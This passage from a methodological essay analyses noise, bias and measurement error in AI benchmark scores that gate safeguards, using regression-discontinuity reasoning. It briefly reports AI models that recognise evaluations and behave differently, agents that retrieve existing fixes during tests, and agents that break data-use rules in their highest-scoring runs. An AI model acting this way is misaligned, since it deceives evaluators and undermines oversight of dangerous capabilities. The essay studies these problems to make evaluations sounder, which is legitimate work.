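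Which components of the noise matter depends on how the score is used. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on grading by language models, separates relative error, which changes the order of the things being scored, from absolute error, which also includes shifts they all share. A leaderboard needs only the order, but a gate compares each model's score with a fixed number, so a shared shift changes how many models trigger the gate's action.

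METR measures *time horizons* in a similar way. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, METR uses about 230 tasks from around 80 families and typically gives a model eight attempts at each task. It computes confidence intervals by resampling families, tasks and attempts, which keeps related tasks together.

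### How large each source is

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides the best evidence on answer randomness. The researchers tested three models on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two agent programs and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Across the combinations, the SD between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic, did not reduce the variation. Small differences in rounding and in how servers group requests can change one word early on, and the agent then follows a different path.

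These SDs are small compared with the 5 points in the running example, partly because averaging over 500 tasks removes more noise than averaging over 84, and partly because every run used the same tasks. One combination solved 31.4% of tasks, with an SD of 1.0 points between runs. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a new draw of 500 tasks, so rerunning the same tasks revealed less than a quarter of the total variance.

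How much of the noise comes from the choice of questions and how much from variation in the answers differs from test to test. In Wang's comparisons of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the choice of questions contributed more at a temperature of 0.2 and the answers contributed more at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, Messing attributed about 80% of the variance in the average score to differences between questions and only 2.7% to the wording of the prompt.

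Much of the answer noise can come from borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent with the same setup, with an average score of 67.28 out of 100 and an SD of 0.94. Of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Whether the agent finished its tasks accounted for 60.5% of the variance.

On a single task, noise can be even larger relative to the differences between systems. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. They scored the result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The SD between runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairing averages. This SD also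 includes the effect of any changes that the companies hosting the models made during the runs, which outsiders cannot hold constant.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on the computing environment, in which one Claude model ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power. Going from the strictest limit to no limit cut the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5% and raised the score by 6 points. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. These differences are part of the true score if every official run uses the same limits, but they become noise if the available resources vary between runs. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though it did not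 measure by how much, and it suggests running tests at several times and on several days.

Infrastructure does not always have a large effect. When METR (2026) changed both its tasks and its evaluation software, it attributed most of the change in time horizons to the new tasks and to chance within runs. Increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 also made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

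Graders can be the largest source of variance in a score when no answer key exists. Messing had three language models judge 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In Messing's safety and political applications, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53% to 70% too small.

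A larger question set does not solve this problem. Anand collected 350,000 judgments of 42 systems, from up to nine judges, and wrote the error variance of a system's score relative to the others as

σ²(si)/n_i + σ²(sj)/n_j + σ²(sij)/(n_i n_j) + σ²(e)/(n_i n_j n_r).

Here s stands for systems, i for questions, j for judges and e for the residual, and the n's count the questions, judges and repeated gradings. The term σ²(sj) measures the tendency of judges to favour particular systems, and only adding judges reduces it. On questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversation, a single current judge scoring answers from 0 to 5 could not exceed a reliability of 0.798, however many questions were used. Five judges could reach 0.8 with 30 questions. Having judges pick the better of two answers raised the limit to 0.986, but systems then won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first.

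A judge's scoring tendencies are part of the true score if the gate always uses that judge, but they become noise if the developer replaces the judge between one model's official run and the next. Replacing the whole benchmark has a similar but larger effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compares five models on four safety benchmarks, attributes 58.8% of the random variance to models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others.

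Some published "noise" figures measure variation between versions of a model rather than the error in one version's score. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), for example, measures how scores vary between the last versions saved during training. This helps developers compare training methods, but a gating decision is about one finished version, and each version has its own true score.

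### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Let θ be the ability that the developer wants to measure. The gate score is then

Z = θ + b + noise,

where b is the *bias*, the part of the error that stays the same in every run. The true score is U = θ + b. Averaging K independent runs divides the SD of the noise by √K and does nothing to b.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' results, the same model in the same agent program solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at a temperature of zero, with an SD between runs of 1.0 in both cases. An evaluator who used only a temperature of zero would get consistent scores, with no sign that the model could score 11 points higher.

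This is a failure of *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Lewis in which changing how an agent program managed the model's limited memory for text raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. For a gate on dangerous capabilities, weak elicitation makes b negative and can leave models without safeguards they should have. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluators, recommends tuning prompts and settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another, because tuning on the final questions would push b upward.

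Test questions that leaked into a model's training data also make b positive. NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secret questions do not help if an agent can look up the answers during the test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the existing fix. Once Cursor hid the history of code changes and restricted internet access, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The bias was about 14 points for one model and 21 for the other, so no single shift in the cutoff could correct for both.

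Bias can also come from the test or the analysis. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated its time horizon estimates more for recent models than for older ones. The correction lowered some estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, and that it may recognise a test without saying so. If this happens in every run, the score measures behaviour under test, and b is the difference between that and behaviour in use.

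### When the noise is not exogenous

A bias b that stays constant does not by itself make the noise endogenous, because exogeneity concerns cases with the same true score U, and U already includes b. Two models with U = 70 may differ in real ability because one saw the questions in training, but the noise in the official run is still exogenous if it is unrelated to that difference.

The assumption can fail if an analyst mistakes bias for noise. Suppose the official run used public questions, and the analyst reruns the models on secret ones and treats the whole difference between the scores as noise. Part of that difference comes from public questions that leaked into the training data. Developers who carefully remove test questions from their training data may also be careful in other ways that reduce incidents, in which case the supposed noise would be related to the outcome.

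It can also fail when a model recognises the test in only some runs. For example, two kinds of model might both have a true score of 60. The first kind scores about 60 every time, with an SD of 5. The second scores about 80 in the half of runs where it does not recognise the test and about 40 in the other half, with an SD of 5 around each value. The first kind reaches 70 in 2% of runs and the second in 49%. If the kinds are equally common, about 96% of the models that reach 70 are of the second kind, which may cause more incidents after release because their real ability is nearer 80. If so, among models with the same U, those with high scores would be more dangerous than those with low scores. The mix of the two kinds is still the same just above and just below 70, so the problem mainly affects methods that rely on the noise further from the cutoff.

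Cheating can create the same pattern. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on data use, including the seven with the highest scores. Without those runs, the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695. If the agents that sometimes break rules in tests also do so for customers, an unusually high score is a sign of future incidents.

A third possibility is a fault that outlasts the test. NAAIMES notes that an error in the software that serves a model can degrade its performance without anyone noticing. A rerun after a repair would give a different score, so the fault counts as noise. But if the developer releases the model without fixing the fault, the fault affects the number of incidents as well as the official score.

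An analyst can look for such links among models on the same side of the cutoff, since in a sharp design these all received the same action. The analyst reruns the evaluation many times on each model and uses the average score as an estimate of U. If the noise is exogenous, models whose official score was above their average should have about as many incidents as models with the same average whose official score was below it. A few reruns are not enough, because the average would be imprecise and the official score would still contain information about U that the average missed.

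## What the jump means when the gate acts on a noisy score

In the running example, noise in the official run puts about 26 of every 1,000 models on the wrong side of 70. Despite these errors, the comparison at the cutoff is valid if the analyst uses the same score as the decision-maker. But the noise affects which models score near 70, and this changes the size of the jump.

### Why the comparison stays valid

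A sharp design requires the score to decide the action, and the gate score does so whatever the true scores are. A model with a true score of 66 that scores 70 gets the safeguards, and a model with a true score of 74 that scores 69 does not. The gate has misjudged both models, but the analyst can still tell from the score what each one received. (This breaks down if the analyst has a different score from the one that decided.)

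The design also needs average potential outcomes to be continuous at the cutoff, and here noise helps. Write α₀(u) for the average of Y(0) among models with true score u, g(u) for the density of true scores, and p(z | u) for the density of gate scores among models with true score u. If the noise is exogenous, then

E[Y(0) | Z = z] = ∫ α₀(u) p(z | u) g(u) du / ∫ p(z | u) g(u) du.

This is a weighted average of α₀, and z enters only through the weights p(z | u). With normal noise, a tiny change in z changes each weight by a tiny amount, so the average cannot jump. The same holds for Y(1). Eckles and colleagues point out that the argument needs only a bounded α₀ and a density p(z | u) that is continuous in z.

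This means α₀ itself may jump. Suppose models become able to carry out a certain kind of attack once their true score reaches 70, and incidents without safeguards step up from 10 to 20 per million sessions at that point. If the gate measured true scores perfectly, the step would fall exactly at the cutoff, and nobody could separate it from the effect of the safeguards. With a noise SD of 5, about 18% of the models that score 69.9 have true scores of 70 or more, compared with 19% of those that score 70.1. Their average incidents without safeguards would be 11.8 and 11.9, so the step has almost no effect on the comparison.

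When the noise is very small, the averages are continuous at the cutoff but can still change steeply there. For normal noise with SD ν, Eckles and colleagues derive a limit on the slope proportional to 1/ν and a limit on the curvature proportional to 1/ν², ignoring logarithmic factors. With an SD of 0.1, most of the step from 10 to 20 incidents would occur within a few tenths of a point of the cutoff. An analyst whose nearest models were a full point away would mistake it for a jump.

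### The models that score exactly 70

The jump equals the effect at the cutoff, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = c]. To express this in terms of true scores, let τ(u) be the average effect among all models with true score u. Then

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = c] = E[ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | U, Z = c] | Z = c ] = E[τ(U) | Z = c].

The first equality always holds: it averages the effects within each true score and then across true scores. The second requires exogenous noise, because it replaces the effect on models that have true score u and happened to score c with the effect on all models that have true score u. By Bayes' rule, the density of true scores among models that score c is p(c | u)g(u)/f(c), where f(c) is the density of gate scores at c. The effect at a noisy cutoff is therefore

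τ_c = ∫ τ(u) p(c | u) g(u) du / f(c).

A true score gets a large weight if many models have it and if those models often score c.

In the running example, both the true scores and the noise are normal, so the true scores of models that score z also follow a normal distribution, with

mean = 50 + r(z − 50) and SD = 10√(1 − r).

With a reliability r of 0.8, models that score 70 have true scores averaging 66, with an SD of 4.5, and about 81% of them have true scores below 70. This is *regression toward the mean*. Models with true scores of 65 and 75 are equally likely to score 70, but a true score of 65 is 7.4 times as common as one of 75. Measurement error has therefore raised the scores of most models that score 70, which is a disadvantage for a developer hoping to avoid the safeguards.

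Because the effect −4 − 0.3(u − 70) is a straight line in u, its average equals its value at the average true score. Models at the cutoff have an average true score of 66, so the jump is −4 − 0.3(66 − 70) = −2.8, whereas the effect at a true score of 70 is −4. The jump is an average over all models at the cutoff. The middle 95% of them have true scores from 57 to 75, and the effect on them ranges from almost nothing to −5.4.

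### An old dispute about bias

An April 1990 article in *Evaluation Review* claimed that random error in the score and the regression toward the mean it causes bias the estimate. Cappelleri, Trochim and colleagues (1991) rejected the claim with a conceptual argument and simulations in *Random Measurement Error Does Not Bias the Treatment Effect Estimate*. They dealt with the case where the effect is the same at every score.

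Adding a baseline to the running example shows why they were right. Suppose that a model with true score u causes 15 + 0.4(u − 70) incidents per million sessions without safeguards, and that safeguards prevent 4 incidents in every model. Without noise, the incident rate would drop from 15 to 11 at the cutoff. With a noise SD of 5, models near the cutoff have true scores averaging 66, so the rate drops from 13.4 to 9.4. Regression toward the mean lowers the rate equally on both sides of the cutoff, so the difference is still −4.

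If the effect varies with the true score, the jump does change with the noise. Trochim, Cappelleri and Reichardt (1991), in a sequel under the same title, traced the apparent bias in this case to where people evaluate the effect. Researchers who simulated such data had usually set the size of the effect at the mean of the true scores, but regression discontinuity estimates it at the cutoff. In the running example, safeguards add 2 incidents at the mean true score of 50, so a researcher who took +2 as the right answer would think a jump of −2.8 was badly biased. However, +2 is correct for models at the mean true score, and −2.8 is correct for models at the cutoff.

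The reply *“Regression-Discontinuity Design” By Any Other Name Might Be Less Problematic* (1991) argued that Trochim and colleagues' own simulations showed the method could be biased in practice, and proposed new tests and restrictions on its use. The formula for τ_c does not answer that criticism, because it gives the jump in an unlimited population. An analyst has to estimate the jump from a limited number of cases, and a badly chosen curve can produce a false jump.

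### Where exogenous noise matters

The jump is the average effect on models that score 70 even if the noise is not exogenous, provided that average potential outcomes are still continuous. That continuity follows from Lee's argument without exogeneity, because a model's type can include anything settled before the official run. The analyst needs exogeneity to translate the jump into effects at true scores. Dong and Kolesár draw the same distinction for a related problem, with a slightly weaker condition for the translation. They require the noise to be unrelated to the average effect among cases at the cutoff with a given true score, but allow it to be related to the level of the outcome.

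The earlier example of models that sometimes recognise a test shows what can go wrong. The two equally common kinds of model both have a true score of 60, but one scores steadily and the other swings between about 80 and about 40. Suppose safeguards prevent 1 incident in each steady model and 7 in each erratic one. The average effect at a true score of 60 is then −4 incidents per model.

A score of 70 is two SDs from the steady kind's usual score and two SDs from what the erratic kind gets in its good runs, but only half of the erratic kind's runs are good. Among models that score exactly 70, steady ones are therefore twice as common as erratic ones, and the average effect is (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(−7) = −3. Using the formula with τ(60) = −4 would give the wrong answer for these models, but the jump would still give their actual average effect.

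In a fuzzy design, how to interpret the jump also depends on which models are compliers. A committee might see other evidence about each model and waive the safeguards for those with true scores below 65. If no model below the cutoff gets safeguards, about 59% of the models that score 70 are compliers, with an average true score of 69. The jump in incidents divided by the jump in the probability of safeguards is about −3.7, compared with −2.8 if the committee waived nothing. The test and the safeguards are the same in both cases, but the ratio changes because the waivers exclude many models whose test scores were higher than their true scores.

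### One effect curve, three jumps

Suppose three developers use the same safeguards and the same cutoff of 70, and their models have the same distribution of true scores. They differ only in how many questions they draw for each official run. At pass rates near 70%, the noise SD is about 2.5 points with 336 questions, 5 with 84, and 10 with 21.

| Noise SD | Reliability | Average true score at a gate score of 70 | SD of those true scores | Share below 70 | Jump |
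|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.94 | 68.8 | 2.4 | 69% | −3.6 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 66.0 | 4.5 | 81% | −2.8 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 92% | −1.0 |

Any given model would benefit equally from the first developer's safeguards and the last developer's, even though the first developer's jump is more than three times as large. The three jumps differ because the tests differ in how many weak models reach a score of 70, and safeguards do little for weak models.

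When τ is a straight line with slope b and true scores are normal with mean μ, the relation is

jump = τ(c) − b(1 − r)(c − μ).

Noise does not change the jump if the effect is constant (b = 0) or the cutoff is at the population mean (c = μ). Here b = −0.3 and c − μ = 20, so the jump is −4 + 6(1 − r). It reaches zero at a noise SD of about 14, which is typical of a test with about ten questions. A perfectly executed study would then find no effect at the cutoff, even though the safeguards prevent 4 incidents in a model with a true score of 70.

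As the noise increases further, the jump becomes positive and approaches +2, the average effect over all models. A score that was almost pure noise would assign safeguards almost at random, so the comparison would be close to a randomised experiment on the whole population. Some methodologists therefore count noise as an advantage. Lee and Lemieux observe that with a less reliable test the jump averages effects over a broader group. For a model with a true score of 50, the weight p(c | u)/f(c) is 0.004 when the noise has an SD of 5 and 0.5 when it has an SD of 10. In a simple average over the population, its weight would be 1.

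A broader group helps show what safeguards would do if every model had them. But it makes the effect of safeguards on models near the danger level harder to isolate, because it mixes in the effects on models nobody meant to restrict.

### Different populations at the same cutoff

The direction of the shift depends on where most cases lie. MDRC's *A Practical Guide to Regression Discontinuity* gives an example with three types of candidate, whose true scores are 3 points below the cutoff, 5 above it and 7 above it. With little noise, almost everyone who scores at the cutoff belongs to the type 3 points below. With more noise, stronger candidates join that group. The three types then make up 70%, 20% and 10% of it, and its average true score rises to 0.4 points below the cutoff.

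An analyst can calculate the shift without assuming a normal distribution of true scores. For normal noise with SD σ, the slope of p(z | u) in z is p(z | u)(u − z)/σ². Averaging this over true scores and rearranging gives

E[U | Z = c] = c + σ² f′(c)/f(c),

which statisticians call Tweedie's formula. The ratio f′(c)/f(c) is the proportional rate at which the density of gate scores changes at the cutoff. In the running example the density falls by 16% per point at 70, so the average true score is 70 − 25 × 0.16 = 66. The analyst can estimate the ratio from a histogram of all gate scores, and σ from repeat runs. If the density were rising at the cutoff, the average true score would be above 70.

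The jump can therefore change over time even if the test and the safeguards do not. Suppose the mean true score of new models rises from 50 one year to 60 the next. Models that score 70 then have true scores averaging 68 instead of 66, and the jump grows from −2.8 to −3.4. An analyst comparing the two years might wrongly conclude that the safeguards had improved. If the mean rose to 80, the models scoring 70 would mostly be strong models with unlucky runs, and the jump would be −4.6. The jump also depends on the spread of true scores. If their mean is 50 but their SD is only 5, the 84-question test has a reliability of 0.5, and the jump is −1.

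A jump estimated from pooled populations weights each one by its share of the models that score near the cutoff. Suppose an analyst pools equal numbers of models from two groups of developers, with mean true scores of 40 and 60. The jumps in the separate groups are −2.2 and −3.4. The stronger group supplies about 96% of the models that score near 70, so the pooled jump is about −3.35. A study that reports a jump should also report the noise SD and the distribution of gate scores, so that readers can work out which models' effects the jump averages.

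### The effect at the intended capability level

A developer might set the cutoff at 70 because it considers models with that level of ability dangerous. Reading −2.8 as the effect on such models would understate the benefit by 30%. Correcting the figure requires knowing how the effect varies with the true score, which cannot be determined from a single jump. The table shows three effect curves that all produce a jump of −2.8 when the noise has an SD of 5.

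| Effect on a model with true score u | Effect at u = 70 | Jump, noise SD 2.5 | Jump, noise SD 5 | Jump, noise SD 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.8 for every model | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| −4 − 0.3(u − 70) | −4 | −3.6 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| −15.1 from 70 upwards, 0 below | −15.1 | −4.7 | −2.8 | −1.2 |

The last curve is plausible for safeguards that block one dangerous ability and have no effect on models that lack it. A second gate with a different noise level, applied to a similar population of models, would help distinguish the curves. With only one gate, the analyst needs further assumptions to do so. In *Exam Schools, Ability, and the Effects of Affirmative Action*, Rokkanen (2015) addressed a similar problem for applicants to selective schools who were far from the admission cutoff by modelling several test scores as noisy measures of the same underlying ability.

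There is some evidence from education that effects vary less with the score than one might fear. Bloom, Bell and Reiman (2020), in *Using Data from Randomized Trials to Assess the Likely Generalizability*, examined how the effects of six educational programmes, from preschool to high school, varied with pupils' earlier test scores. Because the trials were randomised, they could estimate effects across the range of scores and check how well an estimate at one cutoff applied elsewhere. According to MDRC's *New Journal Article Examines the Likely Generalizability of Educational Treatment-Effect Estimates*, the results suggest that cutoff estimates can be considerably more general in practice than in theory. This is only weak support for assuming that effects are the same at every score in an AI evaluation, because a reading programme can help pupils at every level, whereas safeguards against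 a dangerous capability may have nothing to prevent in a model without it.

For some decisions, −2.8 is the right number as it stands. Suppose the cost of safeguards is worth 3 incidents per million sessions. They are then worthwhile for a model known to have a true score of 70, but not for a model about which the developer knows only that it scored 70. If the developer can adjust only the cutoff, it should raise it slightly, to 70.8. At that gate score the average effect is exactly −3, even though safeguards are worthwhile for every model with a true score above 66.7. The developer cannot identify those models with this test. (It could also buy a less noisy test, which is a different policy with a different effect.)

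The jump is less informative about large changes to the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 70 to 65 would give safeguards to another 53 of every 1,000 models, with an average effect of −2.1 on those models. The jump also differs from the average effect on all the models that now have safeguards, which is −3.9 because many of them scored well above 70.

### The charge of reverse engineering

A sceptic may object that nobody set out to learn the average effect on models that score exactly 70 on a test with a noise SD of 5, and that analysts report it only because their method produces it. Mogstad and Torgovitsky (2024), in *Instrumental Variables with Unobserved Heterogeneity in Treatment Effects*, call this practice *reverse engineering*, in which the researcher starts with an estimator and then looks for a causal interpretation of what it estimates. Their examples include work on regression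 discontinuity. They contrast reverse engineering with *forward engineering*, in which the researcher first chooses a target and then builds an estimator for it.

The economist Angus Deaton made a similar complaint about local effects in general. *Better LATE Than Nothing* (Imbens, 2009) quotes him as saying that researchers "have control over the light" but let it fall where it may, then declare that whatever it shows is what they were looking for. Imbens replied that a credible estimate for part of a population is better than a doubtful one for all of it. He imagined officials in California who are considering smaller classes and have three studies: an experiment in Tennessee, a regression discontinuity study in Israel, and a comparison of larger and smaller year groups in Connecticut. None of them estimates the effect in California, but he argued that each should shift the officials' expectations,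 by an amount that depends on how credible it is and how similar its setting is to theirs.

Dong and Kolesár anticipate an objection to their estimand, the average effect on cases whose observed score equals the cutoff. They reply that the same objection could be raised against the original result by Hahn and colleagues, which concerns a score measured without error. They consider both results useful because each separates internal validity (whether the estimate is a true effect for the cases it describes) from external validity (whether it applies to other cases).

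This is a good reply to anyone who accepts ordinary regression discontinuity and rejects only the noisy kind, but it doesn't show that the estimate is useful. At a gate, it sometimes is. A developer deciding whether to move the cutoff slightly would choose, before seeing any data, to estimate the effect for models that score about 70, because those are the models whose safeguards would change. A regulator who wants to know what safeguards do for models of a given capability would need a different estimate, which requires the extra assumptions.

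Mogstad and Torgovitsky's main evidence against reverse engineering concerns linear instrumental-variable estimators, whose usual interpretation can fail when researchers add control variables or study treatments with several levels. The jump in a sharp design is less vulnerable because its interpretation requires continuity but no linear model. The ratio of jumps in a fuzzy design is an instrumental-variable estimate, so the concern applies more strongly when analysts add controls to it.

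Noise does strengthen the objection in one respect, because the capability level to which the estimate applies then depends on the length of the test as well as on the cutoff. With a perfect score, the cutoff alone fixes that level. If the developer doubled the test from 84 questions to 168, the effect at the cutoff would change from −2.8 to −3.3, even with the same models, safeguards and cutoff.

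## When the analyst's score is not the one that decided

The comparison at a noisy gate works because the analyst has the same score that the decision-maker compared with the cutoff. Outsiders often lack that score. A researcher may rerun a public benchmark after the developer has used its own run to decide, or may estimate how much compute went into a model. Other fields have the same problem. Dong and Kolesár surveyed regression discontinuity papers in leading economics journals and found that 23% used a running variable with measurement error, mostly from rounding or grouping.

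### How the jump disappears

Suppose the gate acts on true scores, so that every model with U ≥ 70 gets safeguards, while the analyst has a score X that adds normal noise with an SD of 5. Only 19% of the models with X = 70 then have safeguards, since the other 81%, as before, have true scores below 70. In general,

P(safeguards | X = x) = Φ((x − 75)/5.6),

where Φ(k) is the share of a normal population that lies below k SDs above its mean. The chance reaches 50% at X = 75, because models with that score have true scores averaging 70. Nothing special happens at 70. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other two show what happens if the gate acted on a single official run with noise of its own.

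| Chance of safeguards when the analyst's score is | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate used the true score, analyst has one noisy run | 4% | 19% | 50% | 81% |
| Gate used one noisy run, analyst has another | 12% | 28% | 50% | 72% |
| Gate used one noisy run, analyst knows the true score | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

The last row describes an outsider who averages so many reruns that no noise remains. The chance still rises smoothly because the gate did not use the true score, so more reruns cannot restore the jump.

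The reason is the same in all three rows. Write Z for the score that decided, f for a density, and p(x | z) for the density of the analyst's score among models with gate score z. Then

P(Z ≥ c | X = x) = ∫_{z ≥ c} p(x | z) f(z) dz / f(x).

If the error is continuous, a tiny change in x changes p(x | z) by a tiny amount, so the chance of the action cannot jump. Average outcomes depend on the same weights, so they cannot jump either. Error that enters after the decision smooths both the action and the potential outcomes, whereas noise that enters before it smooths only the potential outcomes. Even with a small error, such as an SD of 1 in the first case, the chance rises steeply but continuously, from 12% at a score of 69 to 79% at 71.

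Some models above 70 lack safeguards and some below have them, but this is not a fuzzy design, as Mori (2019) points out in *Estimating the Variance of Measurement Errors in Running Variables*. A fuzzy design needs a jump in the probability of the action at the cutoff. Here there is no jump, so the usual ratio would be zero divided by zero.

The error can also hide manipulation. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Pei and Shen, 2016) reports a simulation in which the share of cases at each true score fell from 6% to 3.6% at the cutoff, but the drop was invisible in the noisy scores.

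### Why a fitted jump can be too large or too small

An analyst who fits a straight line on each side of 70 will usually find a jump anyway, because straight lines fit an S-shaped curve badly. In the first case above, the chance of safeguards is 0.4% at a score of 60 and 3.7% at 65, and a line through these points reaches 7% at 70. A line through the chances at 75 and 80 reaches 19% at 70. The analyst would see a jump of 12 percentage points that does not exist.

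The outcome also shows a false jump. If incidents without safeguards rise linearly with the true score, and safeguards have the effect in the running example, lines through the same four scores give a false jump of −0.16 incidents. Dividing by 0.12 gives about −1.4, whereas the effect at a true score of 70 is −4. Other scores would give other ratios, and Pei and Shen call it "anyone's guess" whether such a ratio is too large or too small.

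An analyst who knows which models have safeguards might instead fit one line to those models and another to the rest, and compare the two lines at 70. Measurement error shrinks the slopes of these lines towards zero, but the estimate is the gap between their heights, so it is not necessarily cautious.

Suppose safeguards prevent 4 incidents in every model, and incidents change by s for each point of true score. Models with safeguards have true scores averaging 73.7, and noise multiplies the slope of their line by 0.31. The flatter line still passes through the group's average, so at 70 it is too high by 2.6s. Models without safeguards average 49.4, and noise multiplies their slope by 0.78, which makes their line too low at 70 by 4.5s. The estimate is therefore

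−4 + 7.1s.

If incidents rise by 0.4 per point, the analyst estimates an effect of −1.2. If the rise per point, s, exceeds about 0.57, the estimate has the wrong sign. If incidents instead fall by 0.4 per point, the analyst estimates −6.8. The outcome could well fall as scores rise, for example if it counts wrong answers and stronger models give fewer of them.

### Obtaining the logged score

The best remedy is to ask the decision-maker for the score it compared with the cutoff, as logged at the time of the decision and including any rounding or adjustment. With that score, the analyst can estimate the jump in the ordinary way, provided that the log is accurate and the decision was based on the logged score. If a committee acted on a general impression and somebody entered a score later, that score is no better than one from rerunning the evaluation.

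A partial log may be enough. Dong and Kolesár describe a situation in which every case has a rough score with limited error, and cases near the cutoff also have an exact score, so every case can be placed on the correct side. A developer that did not want to publish all its internal results could release them only for models with public scores near 70. That range would have to include every model that the public score might put on the wrong side. Beyond it, the share of models with exact scores should fall gradually, because a sudden change in data quality could itself create a jump.

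An analyst can also estimate the effect from a dataset that mixes exact and noisy scores, even without knowing which are which, according to a result by Battistin and colleagues that Dong and Kolesár cite. Suppose half of the models recorded at 70 have their official score, and the other half have a score with smooth error that is unrelated to outcomes. The share with safeguards then jumps by 50 percentage points instead of 100, and the jump in incidents also halves. Dividing the jump in incidents by the jump in the share with safeguards recovers the effect.

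### Dropping a doughnut

If the analyst cannot get the gate score but knows that the error has a limit, they can use a *doughnut design*, which leaves out every case that might be on the wrong side of the cutoff. Dong and Kolesár show that any score can serve as the running variable if the remaining cases at or above the cutoff are exactly those the rule assigned to the action, and if the usual continuity condition holds for that score. The jump then equals the average effect on cases whose *observed* score is at the cutoff.

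The size of the hole depends on the kind of error. With a cutoff of 70:

| Analyst's score | Cases to drop |
|---|---|
| gate score rounded down to a whole number | none |
| gate score rounded to the nearest whole number | those recorded as 70 |
| bands such as 65 to 74 | the whole band that contains 70 |
| within 2 points of the gate score, either way | from 68 up to, but not including, 72 |

Rounding also changes which effect the jump measures. Suppose a developer rounds its published scores down to multiples of ten. Every model stays on the correct side of the cutoff, but a published 70 covers gate scores from 70 to just under 80. In the running example, safeguards reduce incidents by an average of 3.6 for those models, compared with 2.8 for models whose gate score is exactly 70. The analyst also has to guess how incidents without safeguards would change between published scores of 60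 and 70, and cannot check that guess against the data.

Dong and Kolesár used a study of young voters in Florida to measure how much such coarse data degrades an estimate. People born after 4 November 1990 were too young to vote in the 2008 election but could preregister for later ones. The question was whether preregistering made them more likely to vote in 2012. Dong and Kolesár analysed 186,575 people born within six months of the cutoff, first by day of birth and then as if they knew only the month. In the second analysis they dropped everyone born in November 1990, since the month alone is not enough to tell who could vote in 2008.

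Preregistering increased turnout by an estimated 7 to 8 percentage points when the analysis used day of birth, and by about 10 points when it used month of birth. Some difference is to be expected, because the monthly estimate describes people born throughout November, and eligible people born further from the cutoff were less likely to preregister.

The loss of precision depended on how sharply Dong and Kolesár allowed the curves to bend across the gap. Under their less cautious rule, the 95% confidence interval, which allows for bias from fitting straight lines to curves, was 3 to 12 points with daily data and 2 to 18 with monthly data. Under the more cautious rule, the intervals were 1 to 14 and −27 to 51, respectively. The monthly data therefore gave almost no information about the effect under the cautious rule, even though the sample was enormous and the gap was only one month wide.

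A different problem arises when only some sources round. If one laboratory publishes whole numbers and the others publish decimals, its models will be much more common at exactly 70.0 than at 69.9 or 70.1, and they may differ from the other laboratories' models. Dong and Kolesár advise dropping the round values. The estimate then applies only to laboratories that publish decimals.

A doughnut design fails when the error is unbounded, as with normal noise. In the first case above, an analyst would have to drop every model scoring from 62 to 88 to get misclassification below 1% at every remaining score. Only about one model in 3,000 scores above 88, so there would be almost none to compare with the models below 62.

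### Working back from the observed action

An outsider who knows which models got safeguards can learn something about the error, even when the deciding score is secret. In the first case, half of the models that score 75 have safeguards. If scores and noise are normal and the mean score is 50, the reliability must be (70 − 50)/(75 − 50) = 0.8. The variance of the analyst's scores is 125, so the noise has a variance of 0.2 × 125 = 25 and an SD of 5. Mori uses this idea in a maximum-likelihood estimate that draws on every case. In simulations with 500 cases, estimates from the version that assumes normal scores and noise centred on the right answer in all eight set-ups, including those where the assumption was false. A more flexible version was sometimes unstable when the scores were skewed.

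Estimating an effect requires more than the size of the noise, so Pei and Shen reconstruct the distribution of the deciding score. Their simplest method treats scores as whole numbers and assumes that both scores and errors are bounded. A model with safeguards and an analyst's score of 66 must have had a deciding score of at least 70, so its error is −4 or lower. The most extreme such cases on each side of the cutoff give the range of the error.

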